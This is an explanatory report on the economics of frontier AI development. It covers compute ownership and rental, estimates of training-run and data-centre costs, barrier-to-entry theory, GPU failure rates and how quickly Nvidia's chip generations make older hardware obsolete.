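# Capital requirements and hardware obsolescence as barriers to frontier AI competition

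## What frontier developers buy, and when a high cost is a barrier to entry

A frontier developer is an organisation whose best AI model is at or near the highest capability available. The few such developers all use enormous amounts of compute, the calculating capacity needed to train and run AI models. Compute comes from AI chips, which are processors built for AI. These chips are expensive, and they age quickly because each new generation does more calculation per dollar. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether large costs keep new firms out of a market. AI is an unusual case because its expensive equipment soon becomes outdated.

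The research group Epoch AI tracks who has AI chips, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five leading developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX). Under *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A "large" frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million. Because a fixed computing threshold becomes outdated as models grow, the legislature told a state department to review the definitions every year.

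### Training and inference

During training, software feeds a model a vast number of examples and adjusts its numerical parameters when its output is wrong. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into pre-training, which gives the model broad knowledge, and post-training, which refines it for particular uses. Pre-training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Inference is running the finished model to answer users' questions.

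California's threshold of 10^26 operations shows why so many chips have to work at once. An Nvidia H100, the usual yardstick, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second in the arithmetic common in training. At that speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to reach the threshold, and a hundred thousand would take twelve days. In practice they would need about a month, because real training runs get well under half of the peak speed. The chips also have to keep combining their updates to the model's parameters, so a slow network leaves expensive chips idle.

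A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute in a training run, but OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. "Reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also use more compute per question. So developers run inference (the computation that produces answers) in the same sort of data centre as training. According to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Wanted 30,000 Nvidia Racks but May Get 20,000*, Nvidia's NVL72 system is a rack that combines 72 GPUs (Nvidia's type of AI chip) with other processors, networking, power and liquid-cooling components. Large developers need thousands of such racks. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that the cooling must remove.

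Developers partly choose how to divide their compute. In 2025, OpenAI used about as much compute for inference as for research and training, according to Epoch AI's reading of reported figures. Anthropic leans further towards research. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's share prospectus that serving customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 (*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool.

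### Who designs, owns and uses the chips

The supply chain starts with chip designers. Nvidia is the largest supplier to most data-centre owners and competes with AMD, while Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and Trainium. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading supplier. Data-centre owners buy the chips and provide the building, power and cooling. Model developers use the chips in their own data centres or in someone else's.

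Most of the owners' share belongs to the hyperscalers, the largest builders of data centres: Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* puts their combined holding at 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone had about a quarter of the total and Chinese companies together had just over 5%. Some of the rest belongs to "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips.

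Google designs chips, owns data centres and develops models. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware. The table combines Epoch AI's estimates of compute use with the account of supply in its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quantities are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed as a given stock of chips.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, with 90% range) | Where it came from |
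|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | Parent company's fleet, mostly TPUs |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Parent company's fleet, plus some rented capacity |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its own Colossus data centres in Memphis |

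The ranges overlap substantially, so the order is uncertain. Still, two companies that rent nearly all their computing hardware are clearly comparable to the labs inside Google and Meta. A developer can reach the frontier without owning chips if it can afford to rent them.

The distinction between owning and renting has become less clear since then. SpaceX disclosed in its prospectus, in a passage reproduced by Willison (2026), that it was training its Grok 5 model at one Colossus site while renting capacity across both sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. SpaceX will also lease some of the chips it runs. *SpaceX Signs $51.3 Billion GPU Lease With Apollo* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an entity managed by an affiliate of the investment firm Apollo will buy up to $51.3 billion of Nvidia equipment and lease it to SpaceX. Anthropic, by contrast, plans to depend less on cloud companies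 by leasing equipment and facilities directly (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

Anthropic has a reason for that besides price. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell it compute, have invested in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own need for compute first. A developer that rents compute can buy its way to the frontier only while its suppliers, some of which are rivals, are willing to sell to it.

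### Capital, fixed, sunk and marginal costs

Money spent on chips, buildings and power equipment is capital expenditure, because the buyer pays upfront for something it will use for years. Electricity, repairs and salaries are running costs, paid as the work goes on. Renting turns capital expenditure into a running cost for the developer, but not for the industry as a whole, because the owner still had to buy the chips and sets the rent to recover the money.

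Analyzing competition requires distinguishing between fixed, sunk and marginal costs. A fixed cost stays the same however much a firm produces. A sunk cost is one the firm cannot recover if it shuts down, and *Barriers to Entry* (Carlton, 2005) uses this criterion to separate sunk costs from merely fixed ones. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a new developer spends $7 billion on chips, $2 billion on buildings and power equipment, and $1 billion on the staff and electricity for a training run. All $10 billion is a fixed cost, because it doesn't depend on how many requests the model answers. If the developer gives up after a year and sells the chips for $4.5 billion and the buildings and power equipment for $1.5 billion, it recovers $6 billion. The other $4 billion is sunk, including the full cost of the training run, because nobody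 will buy an uncompetitive model.

Suppose each additional request costs 0.2 cents (the marginal cost), mostly for electricity, as long as the chips have spare capacity. Spread over a trillion requests, the $10 billion adds 1 cent to each, for an average cost of 1.2 cents. Spread over five trillion, it adds 0.2 cents, for an average of 0.4 cents. Because of this economy of scale, a developer with five times as many requests has a third of the average cost, with the same chips and skill.

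Anthropic's accounts show that its compute is a fixed cost. The company buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and it told investors that its compute base did not move with demand in the period. So when demand surged, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported. If demand slumped, the ratio would fall for the same reason.

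Rental costs can also be sunk. Anthropic's take-or-pay agreement with Amazon commits it to pay at least $110 billion through April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can leave only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. Such a contract binds a renter about as tightly as a purchase would from the day it is signed. By contrast, Anthropic can end its SpaceX deal on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

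### Two definitions of a barrier to entry

Whether a $10 billion entry cost is a barrier to entry depends on the definition. The economist Joe Bain defined a barrier in 1956 as an advantage that lets established sellers "persistently raise their prices above competitive levels without attracting new firms". In 1968 George Stigler defined it more narrowly, as a cost that a firm must bear to enter an industry but that "is not borne by firms already in the industry". *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis* (McAfee and Mialon, 2004) traces decades of conflicting American court rulings to this disagreement. Bain counted large capital requirements as barriers, but Stigler did not, so long as newcomers and incumbents have access to the same technology.

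A model in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry* (Schmalensee, 2004) illustrates the difference. Each firm chooses how much to sell, the price falls as total sales rise, and the whole entry cost is sunk. With demand Q = 1 − P and no marginal cost, each of *n* firms sells 1/(*n*+1) at a price of 1/(*n*+1) and earns 1/(*n*+1)² before the cost of entry. If one unit of that profit represents $144 billion, a monopolist earns $36 billion, each of two firms earns $16 billion, and each of three earns $9 billion.

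If entry costs $10 billion, a second firm enters because each of the two firms would earn $16 billion before subtracting that cost. A third stays out because it would earn only $9 billion. The entry cost is a barrier in Bain's sense because the two incumbents each keep $6 billion above their costs without attracting another competitor. It is not a barrier in Stigler's sense, because each incumbent paid the same $10 billion that the third firm would have to pay.

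Under Stigler's definition, a high cost is a barrier to entry only if a newcomer pays more than the incumbents did for chips or financing. SpaceX's lease from Apollo carries a rate of 8.28%, and thezvi put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt at around 8.5% in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At SpaceX's rate, borrowing $10 billion costs $828 million in interest in the first year. If lenders charged an unproven developer 13%, it would pay $1.3 billion. Only the extra $472 million in interest would be a barrier under Stigler's definition, not the $10 billion itself.

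Anthropic says that compute on short contracts usually costs more per unit than compute bought far in advance. A newcomer whose credit is too weak for a ten-year commitment may have to pay the short-term price.

Stigler's view has practical force when a newcomer can bid for customers on equal terms before it builds anything, because an incumbent that charges far above cost will then lose them. But Schmalensee argues that Stigler's definition doesn't help predict entry. In his model, the third firm's decision depends only on its own entry cost. It would still stay out if the incumbents had each paid $12 billion, more than it would have to pay itself. If its own cost fell to $8 billion, it would enter, even if the incumbents had paid only $2 billion. Schmalensee therefore seems right to favour Bain on the question of who can join the frontier. Stigler's test instead determines whether incumbents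 hold an advantage that an equally good newcomer could not buy for the same price.

Two qualifications matter for AI. First, a large fixed cost protects incumbents only to the extent that it is sunk, meaning that a firm can't recover it on leaving the market. If the third firm could resell its equipment for what it paid, it could enter while prices were high and leave when they fell, and that threat would hold prices down. Second, a small number of firms is weak evidence of easy profits. Carlton, drawing on the economist John Sutton, points out that fierce price competition can leave a market with few firms, because fewer of them can cover a fixed cost when prices are low.

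McAfee and Mialon argue that the practical difficulty is risk, since most firms can raise large sums for an entry that looks profitable. A firm that may lose its whole investment has a reason to wait until it knows more about the market, so sunk costs and uncertainty together delay entry even where they do not prevent it. Carlton would focus on that delay and ask how many years entrants take to compete profits away.

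### Why obsolescence complicates the answer

In AI, those years are long compared with the time a chip stays competitive. Chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, capacity that cost an incumbent $10 billion costs a newcomer $5.9 billion two years later. A head start also loses value as fleets grow. OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. Even if every chip from 2023 was still running, those chips made up only about 6% of the 2025 total, so a rival without them was missing little capacity.

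The rival lacked the means to keep up. OpenAI added about 1.36 million H100-equivalents in 2025. A newcomer that waits can buy cheaper chips, but by then frontier developers have larger fleets. Rapid ageing also lowers the chips' resale value, so more of each purchase is a sunk cost and a developer that fails loses more money.

Fast obsolescence forces every developer to keep buying hardware, which favours those with revenue or good credit, but it also reduces the value of the hardware incumbents already own. An incumbent that stopped buying hardware for two years would be in much the same position as a firm that had never bought any.

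## What one generation of a frontier model costs

Published figures for the cost of a single model range from a few million dollars to several billion, largely because people count different things. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost $40 million, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during the training run. It estimates that the same hardware cost $800 million to buy.

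### From calculation to dollars

The easiest cost to estimate is that of the final training run, which produces the model that the developer releases. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. When a model predicts a token in its training data, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, which gives a rule of thumb:

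training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars like this:

cost = training operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and the 3,600 converts seconds into hours.

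Training a hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, just over California's threshold for a frontier model. An H100 running at a third of its peak speed performs 1.2 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the run takes 100 million chip-hours. A hundred thousand H100s would finish it in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs $200 million.

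Small changes in the assumptions change that answer substantially. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. The hypothetical run costs $143 million with the most favourable combination and $667 million with the least favourable.

For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, the rule should count only the parameters each token uses. If a tenth of the trillion parameters are active for each token, the run needs a tenth of the operations, and the formula gives $20 million instead of $200 million. The real saving is smaller because all the parameters still have to fit in the chips' memory, and moving tokens between chips that hold different sub-networks lowers utilisation.

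Reinforcement learning fits the formula less well. In this part of post-training, the model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. The number of tokens depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are, so it can't be counted from a fixed training set. Most of the work is also inference, and chips that generate text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching parameters from memory rather than computing. Even specialists are unsure of the resulting utilisation. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the body of their article and 1% to 10% in its appendix.

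Low utilisation makes these operations expensive. If the invented model also went through reinforcement learning with a sixth as many operations as its main run, at 10% utilisation, it would need another 56 million chip-hours. That would add $111 million, more than half the original cost.

Epoch AI based its estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, on the chips used because it had better evidence about them than about the number of operations. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, running for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the low figures give a cost of $130 million and the high ones $1.2 billion. The true cost probably lies well inside that range.

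Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, cost $490 million. It multiplied 246 million H100-hours by a rental price of about $2, then checked the result by adding hardware depreciation and electricity costs, which gave the same total. Both methods use the same chip-hour figure, which comes largely from vague public statements by xAI, so the check would not catch an error in that figure. Electricity was a small part of the cost. The run used 310 gigawatt-hours, worth $25 million to $62 million at the prices Epoch AI assumed.

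### Four costs of one model

Before the final training run, a developer must pay for experiments to find out what to run and for a cluster, a large group of connected chips, to run it on. The table gives four costs for the invented model, assuming that each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and network, and that the final run uses a tenth of all the compute used for research and training.

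| What "cost" means | Amount | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | $200 million | 100 million chip-hours at $2 |
| All research and training compute, including failed runs | $2 billion | Ten times the final run |
| Purchase price of the cluster | $4 billion | 100,000 chips at $40,000 |
| Renting the cluster for a year | $1.75 billion | 100,000 chips for 8,760 hours at $2 |

Counting only the final training run gives the lowest cost estimate. The Chinese developer DeepSeek counted this way when it reported a cost of under $6 million for its V3 model.

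OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024, but only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The total also includes small-scale experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. Epoch AI estimated these figures from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown investors, and it had to guess how many years OpenAI was spreading its research costs over.

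Denain and Wu had firmer evidence for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs took about 23% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12% of Z.ai's $216 million. Both shares are approximate because Denain and Wu had to estimate what the runs cost. They are also shares of spending rather than of operations, and experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, through failed jobs and waiting.

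These shares imply that research and training compute costs about four to ten times as much as the final runs. Cottier and colleagues had assumed 1.2 to 4 times in 2024. The two ranges are not strictly comparable, because a company's research budget also pays for work on models that it will release later. Still, a frontier model budget based only on the cost of a final run will probably be too small by a large multiple.

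The purchase price is larger again because the cluster outlasts the run. To charge a run for its share, Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip loses value as fast as newer chips improve, so that after a year it is worth 72% of what it cost. This gives an amortised cost, meaning the part of the purchase price that belongs to one period of use:

amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

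There are 8,760 hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the chips lose value. For the hypothetical run on new chips, the formula gives $147 million, and electricity adds about $11 million. Renting costs more, at $200 million, partly because the rent also covers the building and the owner's profit.

Amortised cost is the right measure for a company that keeps its chips busy before and after the training run. A newcomer with no other use for the chips has to spend the whole $4 billion and will not recover all of it. Cottier and colleagues recommend the purchase price as the better measure of barriers to entry.

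A renter generally has to commit to a large cluster for much longer than one training run, so the amount it must be able to pay is closer to the $1.75 billion for a year than to the $200 million for six weeks. The leading developers' actual rental bills are far larger because they also rent compute for research and for serving customers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

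With these definitions, some claims that seem to conflict are compatible. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "more than" $100 million to train, while Cottier and colleagues estimated $40 million. If experiments multiplied the compute cost by 1.2 to 4, as Cottier and colleagues assumed, the total was between $48 million and $160 million.

Pay for research staff would add more. Including equity, it made up 29% to 49% of development costs for GPT-4 and three other models. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) calls a cutting-edge model "a multi-billion-dollar proposition". That description fits the research programme or the cluster, since no final training run with a published estimate has cost $1 billion.

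### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models released up to the end of 2023, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. They found that the amortised cost of the final training run, including electricity, had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). When they used cloud rental prices instead, costs were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year.

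Leaving out the models trained on Google's TPUs made more difference, giving growth of about threefold a year. Google keeps its TPUs for its own data centres and cloud customers, so the researchers had to estimate what the chips cost to make.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a higher estimate for the period since 2020, with training costs growing 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, costs rise 43-fold over three years, compared with 14-fold if they grow 2.4-fold a year. Training compute for frontier language models has grown even faster, at fivefold a year, because a dollar buys more computation each year.

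Cottier and colleagues projected from GPT-4's $40 million that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027. This was cautious for the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in August 2023 that models costing more than $1 billion would appear in 2024 and that there might be a $10 billion model by 2025, Fortune reported. If he meant final training runs, his 2025 figure was far too high, since Grok 4's final run cost about a twentieth of $10 billion.

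Grok 4 nevertheless cost more than the 2.4-fold trend predicted for the most expensive run in July 2025, which was about $310 million. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database over time, and its latest figure, from July 2026, is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. The trend line had reached about $740 million by then.

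Either spending on single runs has levelled off, or developers no longer release enough information for outsiders to see it grow. The second seems more likely, given their budgets. Suppose OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion budget for 2026 on research and training, the same share as in 2025, and a tenth of that half on final runs, the same share as in 2024. Its final runs for the year would cost $2.5 billion, and a model that took 40% of that would cost $1 billion.

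Those shares may have changed, and a new release doesn't always need a new training run from scratch. Still, it is more likely than not that some developer will have completed a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. It is much less certain that the developer will publicly announce the run in enough detail for anyone to estimate its cost.

### What a one-gigawatt site costs

The industry measures its largest data centres in gigawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for land, buildings, construction labour, and mechanical and electrical equipment. The cost is closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of the whole facility's power, because cooling and other overheads use part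 of the supply. A comparison between two sites can therefore be off by a third if one figure is based on server power and the other on facility power.

Other estimates differ mainly in the chips they assume and the prices they use for them:

- The investment research firm Bernstein arrived at $35 billion per gigawatt, as Techflie (2025) relates.
- In May 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gave $38 billion upfront and $0.9 billion a year in running costs, for a site that uses Nvidia's GB200 systems.
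- For Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows, Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* has the highest figure.

A higher price per gigawatt raises the minimum cost of filling a site of this size, even if the newer chips do enough extra work with the same power that computation becomes no more expensive.

Epoch AI calculates that owning and running the site costs $8.5 billion a year, with servers making up 60% of that total. To recover the investment with a return, the owner must earn 24 cents a year for each dollar spent on servers and networking, and 13 cents for each dollar spent on buildings and power equipment. These figures imply that the $38 billion consists of about $21 billion for servers, $3 billion for networking, and $14 billion for buildings, cooling and power equipment.

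The server figure includes more than AI chips. Bernstein estimated that GPUs made up 39% of a site's $35 billion cost, or nearly $14 billion. Mechanical and electrical systems made up close to another third, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, an Investing.com article on the same analysis. Generators and turbines accounted for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, and backup power supplies 4%.

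At the price and level of use that Epoch AI assumes, electricity costs the site about $0.6 billion a year, or 7% of the $8.5 billion yearly total. The lifetime of the hardware affects the total far more. The site costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

Sites of this size take about two years to build. The large American sites that Epoch AI was tracking in November 2025 needed between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of facility power. The shortest time was xAI's own projection for its second Colossus site in Memphis. Epoch AI dates the start from the first visible land clearing or construction, or from local permits, so these times exclude earlier work such as finding land and negotiating a power supply. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI assumes by default that fitting it out, installing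 racks and connecting the network will take another 150 days.

A developer therefore has to plan a site well before it knows what its models will need. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will use 25 times as much by the time a two-year project is complete. A cluster designed to match today's frontier would be far behind when it opened, so a newcomer has to finance a site for a model two years away based on what it can show investors now.

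### Why research needs compute of its own

Most research compute has gone to experiments, but researchers now also use a lot of inference through coding agents, AI systems that write software and launch and monitor training runs with limited supervision. In October 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the figure at the 90th percentile was $23,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

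Both numbers had risen quickly. OpenAI's earlier *Research acceleration* report (2026) put the mid-August median at just over $600 and the 90th percentile at just over $7,000. By September the median was about $1,500, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the researchers' spending as doubling roughly every month.

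At $2,400 a day, a year of 250 working days comes to $600,000, nearly twice the $330,000 that Cottier and colleagues used as the median yearly cost of a research staff member, including shares. List prices exaggerate the expense because they include OpenAI's profit margin, but the agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments or serve customers.

Spending on agents is still small compared with the rest of the compute budget. If OpenAI had a thousand researchers who all used the median amount, their agents would cost $600 million a year at list prices, a little over 1% of its $50 billion compute budget. The heaviest users push the real average well above the median, and the agents' share will soon be large if it keeps doubling every month. For now, agents probably affect the budget more through the experiments they make possible than through their own cost.

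Agents speed up writing the code for experiments, so each researcher can test more ideas, and each test needs chips. OpenAI reported that its number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company cautions that its supply of compute had also grown, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from the agents. It also expects compute to limit research more as other bottlenecks ease.

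In a survey for OpenAI's November report, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the agents for three months. On a separate question about staff, the median was 40% of the team's headcount. These are hypothetical answers from people who like the tools, but they suggest that researchers think they could do more with agents and fewer colleagues or chips than without agents. A rival with good researchers but little compute would be short of the compute needed to run both experiments and agents.

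OpenAI's research seems to absorb spare computing capacity readily. On August 7, for example, the company tightened security around Astra, its most capable class of models, after early evidence that these models might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. According to OpenAI, work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

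## How new chips make old ones obsolete

How long an AI chip lasts depends on what its owner needs from it. Its physical life ends when it breaks. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to keep running, including the cost of not using the same power and space for something else. Its frontier life ends when it is no longer good enough to train or serve a leading model competitively.

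The Nvidia H100, released in 2022, has had the shortest time as a frontier chip. Epoch AI estimates that newer Blackwell chips supplied most of OpenAI's compute by the end of 2025. Most H100s still worked then, and their owners were renting them out for about $2 an hour each.

### How long chips physically last

According to a widely repeated claim, heavily used GPUs fail after one to three years. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke traced the claim to a social-media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous investor quoting an unnamed "GenAI principal architect" at Google. Goedecke suspects the quotation came from a paid interview with Tegus, a company that sells insiders' answers to investors. If so, the architect would have had a reason to sound certain.

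*Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, by Shilov, reported an architect's claim that datacenter GPUs can have short service lives, but warned that the architect's identity was unverified. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), an academic draft on competition, nevertheless uses the same architect's claim as its evidence for physical failure, and BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* repeats it for general readers.

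If no heavily used GPU survived beyond three years, at least a third would fail in an average year. Meta's experience with Llama 3 suggests a much lower rate. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s. Data Center Dynamics reports that faulty GPUs caused 148 of them and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had destroyed a chip, Meta would have been losing about 9% of its GPUs a year, the same rate Shilov calculated.

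Many faults don't destroy hardware. *Leto* (2026) reports that ByteDance resolved 22.7% of the failures in 19 large training jobs by restarting on the same hardware. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day on a later Meta job with about 32,000 GPUs. The GPUs and their memory caused just under a third of these, or about 3 per 100 GPUs a year, assuming eight GPUs to a server. The same researchers expect a 100,000-GPU job to fail every 18 minutes, which would imply about 9 per 100 GPUs a year if the mix of causes stayed the same.

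*Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke et al., 2025) studied 608 H100s at the University of Illinois for 146 days. An H100 can replace a faulty row of memory with a spare, and this repair failed eight times. If staff had replaced a chip after each failure, they would have replaced 3.3% of the chips a year. The chips' average utilisation was only 41%, so they are a weak test of a claim about heavy use.

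Some operators report far higher failure rates. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, with many cases needing repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% after engineers dealt with recurring faults. These rates cover hardware in general, and a machine that needs repair isn't necessarily at the end of its life. But the BlueLM engineers kept previously faulty machines out of large training runs because they were more likely to fail again.

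Most of this evidence covers weeks or months, so it can't show whether chips wear out with age. The Titan supercomputer provides a longer record, from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 GPUs from Titan's first batch, of which 4,220 (22%) failed in nearly seven years. This figure understates the wear, because Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs and its operators must have removed thousands that had no recorded failure. However, investigators linked the failures to bad resistors on the circuit boards, and very few of the GPUs installed from 2016 onwards failed.

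Cloud companies keep chips for a long time too. *On GPU Depreciation*, by ornncompute, reports that Microsoft's Azure planned to retire its V100 machines about seven and a half years after Nvidia launched the chip, although Azure may have bought some of them well after the launch. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired an A100 server.

At a steady failure rate of 3% to 9% a year, 62% to 86% of H100s would still work after five years. Newer chips run hotter than Titan's did and may age faster, but none of the measurements supports a three-year limit.

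Failures at the frontier also waste computing time, because in ordinary large training jobs every chip has to stop when one fails. If a 100,000-GPU job fails every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to restart, it spends only 44% of its time training. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta wrote software that divides the cluster into groups, each training on its own share of the data, so that only the group with the fault has to restart. This raised useful training time to 80%. A newcomer with the same chips but without such software would need almost twice as many chip-hours for the same work.

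### A new generation every year

Nvidia introduced its Ampere generation in 2020, Hopper in 2022 and Blackwell in 2024. It then moved to yearly releases, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and Rubin in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) lists Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. New architectures still arrive about every two years, and the releases in between are upgrades.

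The table compares the main chips. Speed is for 16-bit arithmetic, which all of them support, and a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second. Power is each chip's share of the whole site's supply, including cooling.

| Chip | Shipping from | Speed (petaflops) | Memory | Chips linked as one unit | Site power per chip | System price per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 0.3 | 40 or 80 GB | 8 | 0.9 kW | About a third of an H100's |
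| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | 1.0 | 80 GB | 8 | 1.5 kW | $50,000–70,000 |
| GB200 (Blackwell) | 2024–25 | 2.5 | About 190 GB | 72 | 2.5 kW | $70,000–110,000 |
| Rubin | August 2026 | 4.0 | 288 GB | 72 | 2.5 kW | $69,000–108,000, rack only |
| Rubin Ultra | 2027 (planned) | – | 1 TB | 144 (planned) | – | – |

The prices are rough estimates. The H100 and GB200 prices are for systems of 100,000 chips and come from *Musings on AI Companies of 2025-2026 (Jun 2025)*, while the A100 price comes from a comparison in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives a price of $5 million to $7.8 million for a 72-chip Rubin rack, excluding the network between racks. Rubin's speed and power figures are derived from Nvidia's specification for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 chips. The H100's power figure is based on OpenAI's fleet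 at the end of 2024, and the A100's is the H100 figure scaled down by the ratio of the two chips' rated power.

Nvidia announced full production of Rubin on May 31, 2026 and made its first commercial shipments in August. By the start of December it was shipping over 1,000 racks a month, or 72,000 GPUs, according to *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Every major hyperscaler had ordered Rubin by the end of the summer. A newcomer further back in the queue gets its chips later, so it has less time to use them before the next release.

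The yearly schedule can slip. Nvidia designed a new rack, Kyber, to link 144 Rubin Ultra chips, but the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that it would arrive more than 12 months late, in 2028 (The News International, *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028*, 2026). *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026) attributes the delay to trouble with a circuit board inside the rack. Nvidia replied that its roadmap was intact but did not address the reported delay (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026). If the report is right, Rubin Ultra will have to start in the existing 72-chip racks, and owners of Rubin chips will keep pace with the frontier for longer.

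### Why memory and networking can rule old chips out

The GB200 is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, but the increase in memory matters more for the largest models. The memory available in one linked unit rose about 21-fold, from 640 gigabytes to more than 13 terabytes.

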